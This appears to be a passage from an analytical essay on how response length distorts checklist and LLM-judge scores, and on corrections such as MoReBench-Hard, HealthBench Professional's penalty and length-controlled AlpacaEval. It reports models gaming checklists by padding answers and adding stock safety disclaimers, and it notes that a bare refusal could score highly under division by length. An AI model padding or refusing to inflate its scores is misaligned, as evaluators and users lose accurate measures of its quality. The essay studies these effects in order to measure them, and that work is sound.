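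In the main medical run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or very roughly from 350 to 950 words. The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which reward including something, such as three symptoms of a disease, and absence-based ones, which reward avoiding something, such as factual errors. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. The rest was unclassified.

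Eight versions of the model, saved during training, each answered the same 500 questions. The length and score of each answer were compared with the averages for that question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. The last column of the table gives the resulting correlations between length and score.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Correlation with length |
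|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | .296 |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | .323 |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | .374 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | .421 |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | .113 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | .525 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | .068 |
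| Leaves out something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −.087 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −.005 |

As responses grew longer, they met many more of the criteria for what to include but no more of the criteria for what to leave out, as we would expect if checklists reward length by rewarding coverage. Among the individual categories, scores for safety disclaimers rose most and followed length most closely. A model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer, and a model trained for reflectiveness could do the same with "I may be wrong about this" or "only you can weigh these values".

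The correlation of .525 still doesn't show how much of the improvement came from length, because training changed several things at once. If the model learned which facts the checklists gave credit for and separately became wordier, length and score would rise together from one saved version to the next, even if the extra words didn't raise the score. The near-zero correlation for absence-based criteria has a similar weakness, because those scores hardly changed during training, leaving little variation to correlate with length. Mahmoud and colleagues present these results only as correlations. A better test would compare long and short answers to the same question from the same version of the model.

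### Were the longer answers better?

Mahmoud and colleagues also had three frontier models compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. With the checklist, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%.

The judges without a checklist also rated five qualities and gave an overall score, all from 1 to 7. Training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the ratings for conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The overall score fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

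With these judges, however, length could also lower a score. Their instructions defined a low conciseness score as "extreme padding, repetition, or bloat" and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, with five or more earning the lowest score. A longer answer makes more claims, so it will usually contain more false ones even if the proportion is the same. That seems to have happened here, since answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of .204), but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−.008).

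Both ratings therefore depend on length, in opposite directions. A longer answer tends to include more of the items on a checklist, which raises its score, but it also tends to contain more errors, which lowers its score on a scale based on the number of errors. Neither rating shows whether the trained model's answers would be better or worse than the original model's at the same length.

Responses grew more during training with the less accurate judge. When GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, medical responses became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times for the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. For science questions, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for touching on the right topic without making the required point. By the end of its medical run, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the credits it newly awarded. A long answer touches on more topics, so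 a lenient judge may encourage length more than a strict one. But the researchers ran each combination only once, so the difference could be partly chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical analysis on HealthBench, a benchmark they had not used in training. Physicians wrote its checklists, and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's responses were 1.7 times as long as the original's, and the overall rating without a checklist fell by only 0.24 points. We can't attribute this smaller decline to the different checklists, because the questions were different too.

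None of this involved moral questions, but a model trained on MoReBench's criteria would have a similar incentive to add points to its answers. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the weight in MoReBench, close to the 8.6% for absence-based criteria in the medical checklists.

### Does a list count as moral reasoning?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates models because it scores them on points they weren't told to include. The experts listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models wrote the analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task on 100 of the dilemmas. The same judge decided whether the model's list included the point underlying each expert criterion.

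| Model | Points captured in a list | Score for an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Listing considerations raised the three frontier models' scores by 12 to 20 points and the small models' scores by 25 to 33. Every frontier model beat every small one by more than 9 points in open answers, but Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when both gave lists.

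Some of the gain probably comes from an easier test. An expert criterion might require a response to explain how loyalty to a friend affects its recommendation. An open answer has to give that explanation, but a list can capture the point just by including "explains how loyalty affects the recommendation" as an item. Zhu and Lazar similarly distinguish knowing what matters from organizing it into an argument, and they write that moral reasoning "is not a matter of enumerating as many considerations as possible".

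A change of format can look like a change of character in a trait score. If training teaches a model to answer dilemmas by listing considerations, its checklist score could rise by 10 or 20 points without any improvement in its knowledge of the dilemma or how it weighs the considerations. The answers might not get longer, because a list can fit many considerations into few words. A developer who compares the old and new models at the same length would therefore still credit the new one for its format.

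Mahmoud and colleagues found a larger effect of the same kind. Three strong judges gave the original Qwen model 0.75 out of 1 when it could see the medical checklist before answering, and 0.25 when it could not. Training with GPT-4o-mini as judge never raised its score without the checklist above 0.38. The original model could already produce most of what the checklist required, but it left much of this out when it couldn't see the checklist.

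Scores also depend on which text is judged. When Chiu and colleagues scored thinking traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 14 models at identifying considerations, meeting 32% of the criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4 met 58%. Zhu and Lazar scored open answers from 13 models on the benchmark's 500 public dilemmas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 75.1 while Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 63.4. If the judge saw only a brief summary of Gemini's thinking, the summary may have left out many considerations that were in the reasoning, so a score for the written text can be a poor guide to what a model considered.

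### Would different criteria help?

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria are too specific. Some combine several demands, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite every criterion that broke the benchmark's own rule against favoring one line of argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewrite changed 44% of the criteria, and the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

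Longer answers probably gain less when the criteria are easier, because short answers already meet most of them. Easier criteria also make it harder to tell models apart. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 to GPT-5.4's 89.9. If a model already scores 89 before character training, its score has little room to rise.

Developers often have a model write their criteria, but models and experts can write different ones. For 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar found that 11 models together wrote 597 criteria about framing the dilemma in a balanced way that matched none of the experts' criteria, while the experts wrote 103 that matched none of the models'. For humility about what one knows, the counts were 829 and 285. Another model sorted the criteria, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the difference is large.

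Balance and humility are part of reflectiveness, but they are easy to express in stock phrases. In the dilemma about the colleague's false hours, the long answer's closing paragraph says that there are "many sides to weigh" and that the woman "may not have the full picture". This repeats what the answer has already said, but a judge who missed the earlier, less obvious versions might credit it under checklist items for balance and humility.

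The way a benchmark combines its criteria can also limit the reward for covering everything. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday value dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer must choose between his family's business and the safety of the local rivers. Each dilemma has four possible actions, and each action has about 13 scoring points covering its consequences, justification, risks, responsibilities and feasibility. A judge decides which actions the model's answer supports and what share of each action's points it covers. The final score averages these shares over the supported actions, with extra weight for the action that best fits widely shared values.

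Suppose an answer supports only the best action and covers eight of its 13 points, for a score of 62. If it also supports a second action but covers only four of that action's points, its score falls to 49, because the weaker coverage lowers the average. An answer that supports every option can therefore lose points as it gets longer. But an answer that supports one action still scores higher with each extra point it covers, and Hao and colleagues interpret higher scores as "more complete coverage". Models did worst on feasibility, which tends to require concrete steps, and therefore more words.

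### Do models reason better than people, or only cover more?

Zhu and Lazar note that a score of 60% means little unless we know how people would score on the same task. The experts' 500-word texts provide a small comparison. Their strong versions averaged 0.53 out of 1, and a second group, arguing for the opposite decisions, averaged 0.55. The frontier models' open answers scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with the same judge and scoring rule, but on a different sample of dilemmas.

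A 500-word text allows about 22 words for each of 23 criteria, and a philosopher who has found the decisive consideration may see no reason to address the others. The scores therefore don't show that the models reason better than philosophers. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to give the models the same word limit or ask the experts to cover as much as they could.

People have also rated moral answers without a checklist. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivaled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. They also cite work by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning matched or exceeded human level under favorable conditions. A fuller answer could easily raise ratings of perceived expertise, so results like these support a claim about reasoning only to the extent that the two sets of answers are similar in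 length.

Reflective writing raises the same difficulty when no AI is involved. The medical students who wrote about videos of consultations got higher marks for depth when they wrote more. Their instructions set only a minimum length, so the texts varied in length.

### When longer conversations score lower

More words may not help with empathy. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models handle complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery companies. GPT-5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on three measures. Interactional justice, the closest of the three to empathy or care, is how well the model treated the customer. Procedural justice is how well it handled the process, and distributive justice is whether the remedy suited the harm.

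The researchers estimated how each score changed with the logarithm of the number of words the model wrote, allowing for differences between models and between complaints. The results below are their slopes converted to the effect of doubling the word count.

| Score | Slope | Change when words double |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional justice | −0.554 | −0.38 points |
| Procedural justice | −0.236 | −0.16 points |
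| Distributive justice | −0.066 | −0.05 points |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.20 points |

Ng and colleagues conclude that the judge did not favor longer responses, and suggest that too many words can be a sign of inefficient communication. The remedy score barely changes, which makes sense because a refund is worth the same however many words the model uses to offer it.

The word count covers the whole conversation rather than one reply. Poor treatment can raise the count, because a customer whose complaint is mishandled may object, and the model then writes another reply. Poor treatment can also lower the count, because some customers give up early. The slopes combine these effects with any penalty the judge gives for wordiness.

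The averages for individual replies show a different pattern from those for whole conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 had the highest scores and the second and third longest replies, averaging 64 and 62 words. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-lowest scores and the shortest replies, averaging 42 words, although its conversations were among the longest. Seven models are too few to show that longer replies are better, and these models differ in much besides length, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the judge penalized longer replies.

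Ng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on selected complaint conversations, which raised its interactional score from 2.85 to 3.69. Even if the whole relationship between length and score were causal, the model would have had to write less than a quarter as many words as before to gain 0.84 points. The improvement in how it treated customers is therefore unlikely to be mainly due to length, although the judge may have responded to other features of style.

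The study shows why a developer who measures care over several turns has to decide whether length means words per reply or words per conversation. The two measures can give opposite results.

### A rubric that limits empty reflection

The scores discussed so far either rely on the judge to notice padding or penalize it only slightly. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, wrote explicit rules against padding. They wanted to give a model its values during its initial training, when it learns from billions of words of ordinary text. They had another model insert a short first-person reflection into about 10% of the training documents. Each reflection responds to the preceding text in light of a constitution and cites the relevant sections by number.

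To choose the model that would write the reflections, they had a judge, Kimi K2.5, score samples from several candidates. It rated four qualities from 1 to 5:

- relevance, or whether the reflection picks out what matters in the text
- specificity, or whether it is about this text and couldn't be about any other
- constitution grounding, or whether it cites the right sections and connects them to the text
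- voice and tone, which includes whether its length is appropriate

A reflection passes if its average is at least 4 and no score is 2 or lower.

The grounding score is meant to measure value-grounding directly. If the text contains something the constitution covers, such as violence or deception, a reflection with no citation gets at most 2. Citing sections unrelated to the text earns a 1, and forcing a citation into a reflection on harmless text earns a 2. A correct citation with only a shallow connection to the text gets a 3, so a model can't earn full marks by adding section numbers to a summary.

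The rules against padding cap scores. A reflection that mainly summarizes the text can score no more than 3 for relevance and 3 for voice. An opening that would fit any topic also limits voice to 3. These caps are much stricter than a negative criterion in MoReBench. A summary with perfect scores for specificity and grounding would average exactly 4, which is just enough to pass, so any further fault would make it fail.

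The rubric also ties length to the subject instead of rewarding or penalizing it everywhere. If a text raises no ethical issue, the right reflection is one short sentence, and a long summary of such a text can fail on voice alone. Minder and colleagues added a rule about this to the instructions for the models writing the reflections, because the models kept producing long musings on harmless text. A developer could similarly expect a brief reflective answer when someone asks for a pasta recipe and allow a longer one when someone asks whether to report a friend.

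The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions about 50 times to match 120 human reviews of 83 reflections. By the end, the judge agreed with the reviewers' decisions to accept or reject about 80% of the time. Agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but this figure could differ by 0.13 between runs with the same instructions. All six reviewers also co-wrote the paper. The agreement is moderate and covers the whole rubric, so it doesn't show how reliably the judge detects padding.

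The rubric was also easier to apply than a trait score would be. The judge used it to grade reflections written for training, not the trained model's answers to users, and these reflections averaged 53 tokens with a limit of 128. In the dilemma about the colleague, the last 100 words of the long answer would alone come close to that limit. A developer who used the rubric's caps on full-length answers would need to check that the judge still applies them when a summary follows two useful paragraphs.

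## What do statistical length corrections do to a score?

Unlike rewriting a rubric, which is slow, a statistical correction can, at least in principle, fix scores that a developer has already collected. It uses the score and length of each response to calculate a length-adjusted score, which leaves out an estimated or assumed effect of length. Some evaluators divide the score by the length, some subtract a fixed amount per character, and some use regression to predict the result at equal length. These methods rest on different assumptions about how length affects a score, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

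### Dividing the score by length

*MoReBench* reports a second score for each model, called MoReBench-Hard:

hard score = mean score × 1,000 / mean length in characters

The reference length of 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, has no effect on the ranking, because it multiplies every model's score by the same number. Chiu and colleagues explain that people have limited time to decide on moral dilemmas, so models should think "not only holistically, but also efficiently". The hard score measures efficiency, in points per character. But it removes the effect of length from the original score only if scores are proportional to length, so that cutting a response in half also halves its score.

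Scores rarely work like that, since the first paragraph of a response often covers the main considerations. MoReBench also gives credit for avoiding mistakes, which requires no words. A model that answered every dilemma with "I can't help with that." would include nothing the experts asked for but would avoid every mistake they listed. Going by the benchmark's average weights, that would earn about 10 points out of 100. Since the reply has only 23 characters, its hard score would be over 400. No model in the benchmark behaves this way, but the formula puts no limit on the reward for brevity.

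This correction moved the largest model into first place in every family except Gemini 2.5. A small difference in length can be enough to change the order. The two Qwen models scored within 3 points of each other on all five benchmark dimensions, so the larger one could move ahead by writing a few percent less.

For closed models, the formula usually divides by the length of a summary of the reasoning, so a company could change its models' hard scores just by changing how it summarizes.

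Dividing by length can also create agreement between two sets of scores. A model that is wordy in its reasoning may well be wordy in its answers too, and dividing both scores by length would then make them correlate even if the quality of the reasoning and the answers were unrelated. Across the 14 models, the correlation between scores for thinking traces and scores for final answers was .47 for hard scores and .21 for regular scores. Chiu and colleagues take the higher figure as evidence that models with better traces also give better answers, but it could also reflect the shared division by length. With so few models, either correlation could also be chance.

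### Charging a fixed price per character

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI published in 2026, tests models on 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. A judge scores each response from a checklist written by physicians, and the benchmark then adjusts the score for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000), where c = 0.0000294

On the main scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the correction subtracts about 0.03 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. It raises the scores of shorter responses at the same rate, but even an empty response gains less than 0.06. Changing the 2,000-character reference length would raise or lower all the adjusted scores equally, so only c can affect the ranking.

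The coefficient is meant to match the extra credit that longer responses receive. According to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, which adapted the method, OpenAI estimated the coefficient from how scores varied with length across verbosity levels.

Evaluators still use this correction for new models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collaborative index of medical benchmarks, applied it to 22 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model answered every case eight times, for a total of 4,200 graded responses. The collaboration adjusted each response's score before averaging, and limited only the final average to the scale's range. If individual scores couldn't fall below zero, a response that earned no points could be any length without a penalty.

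When a developer trains or selects models on the adjusted score, c determines how much extra text must raise the unadjusted score to be worth including. An extra sentence of 100 characters must add at least 0.3 points out of 100. This threshold is the same for useful sentences and padding, so the adjusted score can favor leaving out a good point that takes too long to make.

### One pair of models, two winners

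Suppose model A scores 0.60 with responses of 3,000 characters, and model B scores 0.30 with responses of 1,000 characters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Original score | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Score × 1,000 / length | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 0.0000294 per character | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Penalty of 0.00015 per character | 0.45 | 0.45 |

B wins after division, but A wins easily under HealthBench Professional's penalty, because the two methods imply very different scores for A if it wrote only 1,000 characters. Division implies that A would lose two-thirds of its score along with two-thirds of its length, and fall to 0.20. The penalty implies that A would lose only 0.0588 from cutting 2,000 characters, and still score about 0.54.

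Neither formula uses information about what A would write in 1,000 characters. A score of 0.20 is about right if A spreads its points evenly and would stop a third of the way through, but 0.54 might be closer if A would keep its best points and drop the rest.

The last row shows the penalty at which the two models tie. A leads by 0.30 and writes 2,000 more characters, so they tie at 0.30 / 2,000 = 0.00015 per character, about five times OpenAI's coefficient. A developer can do this division for any two models before choosing a correction. If the result is far above any plausible penalty, a linear correction won't change the order. If the result is well below plausible penalties, the longer model's lead depends on its length.

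### Estimating the price from three prompts

Med Evidence Bench, the benchmark that adapted OpenAI's method, shows how to estimate such a slope. It has models interpret Chinese medical cases and scores their answers with checklists. The researchers gave two models a sample of the cases with three instructions: be concise but complete, interpret the report, or interpret it in detail. The median answer grew from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 820 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max. For each model and type of case, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the average score and length under the three instructions.

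| Model and type of case | Change in score per 1,000 characters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, standardized cases | 0.079 | 0.056 to 0.104 |
| Qwen, standardized cases | 0.042 | 0.024 to 0.060 |
| DeepSeek, real laboratory reports | 0.052 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| Qwen, real laboratory reports | 0.057 | 0.033 to 0.083 |

The average of the four is 0.058 per 1,000 characters, and the researchers used it to adjust the scores of all ten models they tested. As the reference, they used the median length for each type of case, which was 1,151 characters for standardized cases and 1,730 for laboratory reports.

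Every case appears under all three instructions, so hard cases can't create a false link between length and score, as they could in a comparison of long and short answers that a model happened to write. But an instruction to give more detail also produces more content, and the researchers acknowledge that their slope combines the effects of length and content. Subtracting the whole slope therefore removes credit for useful additions along with any reward for padding. The researchers present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis.

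The adjustment left the ranking on laboratory reports unchanged. On standardized cases, Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456 and took second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which fell from 0.453 to 0.407. The size of these adjustments suggests that Doubao's answers were roughly 1,000 characters longer than Kimi's. Doubao had led by 0.011, so any slope above about 0.011 per 1,000 characters would put Kimi ahead, and even the lowest confidence limit in the table is twice that. Any of these slopes would therefore change the order, although the change still depends on treating the extra content as something to remove.

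Unlike HealthBench Professional, Med Evidence Bench also stops each response's adjusted score from falling below zero, so the length correction can raise a short answer's score of zero but can't lower a long answer's. On a standardized case, a 500-character answer that earns no points but makes no dangerous error rises to 0.037. A 3,000-character answer with the same raw score stays at zero, though without the floor it would fall to −0.106.

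### A score that rose when the answers got shorter

*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system from the company TietAI and tests it on HealthBench Professional. Several AI agents research a case, pass it to a specialist agent, write the answer and check it. In one update, the developers told the writing and checking agents to keep answers to about 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting filler but keeping drug doses, thresholds and warning signs.

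The published score rose by about one point, from 0.617 to 0.627. Working backwards from the penalty formula gives approximate scores without the adjustment:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 |
| Published score | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Length penalty | 0.070 | 0.023 |
| Score without the penalty | 0.687 | 0.650 |

After the update, the answers seem to have earned about 0.036 less in checklist credit but lost 0.047 less to penalties. For each character cut, the system lost 0.000023 in credit and avoided 0.0000294 in penalties.

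Whether the new answers are better depends on whether 0.0000294 is the right penalty for length. If it is, the update removed text that added too little to justify its length. If the true effect of padding is smaller, the update raised the published score by removing useful content. The rise in the score is also well within the statistical error of about 0.023 that Cruz and Rey-Blanco report.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge instead of GPT-5.4, shortening lowered the score from 0.677 to 0.659. A footnote in the paper reverses these two figures, but the main results table and abstract both give 0.659 for the shorter version. The same edit can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the judge.

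### Predicting the result at equal length

The ratio and the penalty apply the same rule to every model, while regression estimates the effect of length from the judge's choices. The best-known regression method is now mainly of historical interest, though *MoReBench* and Med Evidence Bench cite it as a precedent for their much simpler corrections.

AlpacaEval was a popular test of chat models in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score was the win rate, the average probability that the judge preferred the model's answer. AlpacaEval didn't control for length at first, because people in its data showed a similar preference for long answers. After developers began submitting models to the public leaderboard, it became clear that they could raise their win rates by making the models wordier.

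Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers give more than 50%, and negative numbers give less. The three terms are:

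- **model** = θm − θb, the model's general strength minus the baseline's
- **length** = φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge's choices for this model
- **instruction** = (ψm − ψb) × γ, where γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently

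The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero but levels off at 1 and −1. An answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's therefore gets only a slightly larger boost than one that is two standard deviations longer.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero. This removes the length term, because tanh(0) is zero. They then average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

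In an invented example, a model's general strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the judge's predicted preference for the model is logistic(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. At equal length it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's apparent lead came from its length.

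The formula also keeps two useful properties of the original score. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model with the baseline turns a 40% win rate into a 60% one.

### Did the regression work?

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Original win rate, from concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, from concise to detailed |
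|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The correction almost completely removed the effect of the instruction for Mixtral, but Claude's score still rose 12 points when the instruction changed from concise to detailed. Detailed answers may contain more useful content, and a good correction should still give credit for it, so the remaining gain isn't necessarily a failure of the correction.

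The researchers also compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. After the correction, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from .94 to .98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). The closer agreement suggests that the original leaderboard overrated wordy models, but it can't show that the correction removed exactly the right amount, because Arena voters also like longer answers.

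A developer could cheat by cutting off the model's answers to questions it handles badly. Short answers would then coincide with losses, and the regression would attribute the losses to length and restore the lost score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues slightly penalize large values of the length coefficient φ during fitting, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model terms first.

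That safeguard can cause a problem in character training. Suppose a developer uses the original model as the baseline, and the trained model's responses are on average 200 words longer, with a standard deviation of 60. Most differences then fall between 140 and 260 words, or 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. Over that range, tanh rises only from 0.98 to 1.00. The length term is almost the same for every pair, so the regression can't distinguish a model that wins because it writes more from one that wins because it is better. The safeguard then shifts credit from length to the model, and the correction may remove far too little of the length effect.

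If length does vary enough, the correction can instead remove too much, as adjusting for any mediator can. A model's longest answers may also be its most substantive, so correcting for length can remove part of the score that reflects substance.

The formula also gives a model the same advantage at every length, apart from differences between instructions. In the earlier example of a judge that scores considerations, the new model had no advantage at 100 words and an 8-point advantage at 240, so a single prediction at "equal length" can't represent both.

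### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, also published by LMSYS as *Does style matter?* (2024). Normally, the Arena estimates a strength for each model and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. The correction, called style control, adds terms for the answers' length and for their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. A model's adjusted strength is its estimated strength when both answers match on these features.

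The Arena measures the difference in length relative to the total:

relative difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The Arena divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The Arena also uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. A shared coefficient can be estimated even if one model's answers are always longer than its baseline's, because other pairs of models supply the missing variation. But it assumes that extra length has the same effect on the score for every model.

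Li and colleagues found that length mattered much more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Soumik's judges, by contrast, mostly responded more strongly to formatting than to length, so developers would be wise to correct a judge's scores for both.

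Li and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness. Explaining reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on ordinary votes may attribute some of that improvement to length. They planned randomized trials to deal with this.

The approach has since spread beyond length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), on a rival leaderboard, also has a section on style control. Controlling for emotional tone makes sense when ranking models by reasoning, but for a trait score such as warmth, it could remove most of what the judge is supposed to measure.

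### When the effect of length isn't a straight line

A linear length penalty subtracts as much for the 5,000th character as for the 500th. Figures from Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest that the two don't add equally to the rubric score. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71.

The score rises by 0.21 between the first two groups but by only 0.03 over the next 2,000 characters or so. If these are scores before the penalty, as the wording suggests, the penalty subtracts about 0.06 for those 2,000 characters, twice the rise in score, but it subtracts too little to offset the rise between the first two groups. However, the groups contain different cases, and some of the shortest answers may have scored badly for reasons unrelated to length.

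We'd expect a checklist to produce such a curve, because early sentences can meet many items and later ones have fewer left to meet. A straight line fitted to short responses will then overcorrect long ones, and a line fitted to long responses will undercorrect short ones. Med Evidence Bench's three prompts give only three points per line, too few to show much about the curve's shape.

A correction can instead use the logarithm of length, as Ng and colleagues did for complaint conversations. Each doubling then has the same effect, so going from 80 to 160 words counts as much as going from 800 to 1,600. This allows for diminishing returns, but it can't describe a score that rises and then falls. Hu and colleagues found a hint of that pattern, with a slightly lower win rate for answers of about 900 words than for answers of about 700.

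### Slopes that differ by trait

Using one length slope to correct several traits can leave their scores wrong, because length may affect each trait's score differently. Suppose that, with substance held fixed, each extra word raises the reflectiveness score by 0.05 points and lowers the restraint score by 0.02, for an average slope of 0.015. If training adds 100 words to each response, the added length raises the reflectiveness score by 5 points and lowers the restraint score by 2. A correction based on the average slope subtracts 1.5 points from both, which leaves the reflectiveness score 3.5 points too high and the restraint score 3.5 points too low.

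These numbers are invented, but real slopes also differ in direction. In the medical training runs that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, longer answers met more presence-based criteria but no more absence-based ones. When the model wrote more in complaint conversations, judges gave it lower scores for how it treated the customer. Applying HealthBench Professional's penalty to those conversations would take more points from the ones the judge had already marked down.

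Med Evidence Bench sets the length coefficient to zero when the average slope is negative, so the correction never rewards a model for writing more. But if a judge unfairly marks down long responses on, say, candour, the correction doesn't remove that bias.

Using the same length penalty per character for every category matters less when scores differ widely between categories. *InclusionMed* breaks down its HealthBench Professional scores by type of expertise after applying the same penalty rate to every response. Among its ten leading models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients and 48.8 for safety and ethics. The penalty alone could produce that gap only if the average answers in the two categories differed by almost 7,000 characters, which is unlikely.

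### Slopes borrowed from another benchmark

There is little reason to expect a length coefficient published for one benchmark to fit another. OpenAI made both HealthBench Professional and HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, and the two cover the same field and use the same kind of checklist. Yet the coefficient OpenAI uses for HealthBench Hard is 0.0000784, about 2.7 times the one for HealthBench Professional.

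Per-character coefficients are also misleading to compare across languages. Med Evidence Bench's coefficient of 0.0000575 is about twice HealthBench Professional's, but its answers are in Chinese, which needs roughly two characters to convey what an English word does in about six, including the space. Measured per English word, Med Evidence Bench's slope is the smaller of the two, at about 0.00012 compared with about 0.00018 for HealthBench Professional.

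The dilemma about the colleague's false hours shows what borrowing a length correction could do to a trait score. The long answer scored 75 and the short one 60, and padding accounted for 5 of the 15 points between them. On a scale from 0 to 100, HealthBench Professional's penalty would take 2.6 points off the long answer for its roughly 900 extra characters, about half of the 5 points the padding added. Dividing by length, with the short answer's 80 words as the reference, would cut the long answer's score from 75 to 25. Neither result matches the 70 that the judge gave the long answer after its padding was deleted.

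A developer can avoid the worst of these errors by estimating a separate slope for each trait, using the actual evaluation's judge and prompts. The three instructions from Med Evidence Bench would work for this. It is best to give them to both the original and the trained model, because the two may differ in how much they gain from extra words, as DeepSeek and Qwen appeared to on standardized cases. But an instruction to answer the dilemma in more detail could easily produce both the useful paragraph about the woman's own risk and the repetitive closing paragraph. Subtracting the resulting slope would then remove some of the score earned by substance, even though the slope is right for this judge and trait.

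## Can responses be compared at equal length instead?

A statistical correction estimates how a model would score at a length it may rarely have written. A developer can instead give the judge responses of equal length, by pairing responses that happen to match, asking both models for a set length, cutting the longer response short, or having another model rewrite it. None of these methods requires estimating how scores vary with length, but each can change something besides length.

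### Matching responses by length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, which average 364 words. For a version called AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each of the 805 instructions five more times, once in each 200-word interval from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same interval.

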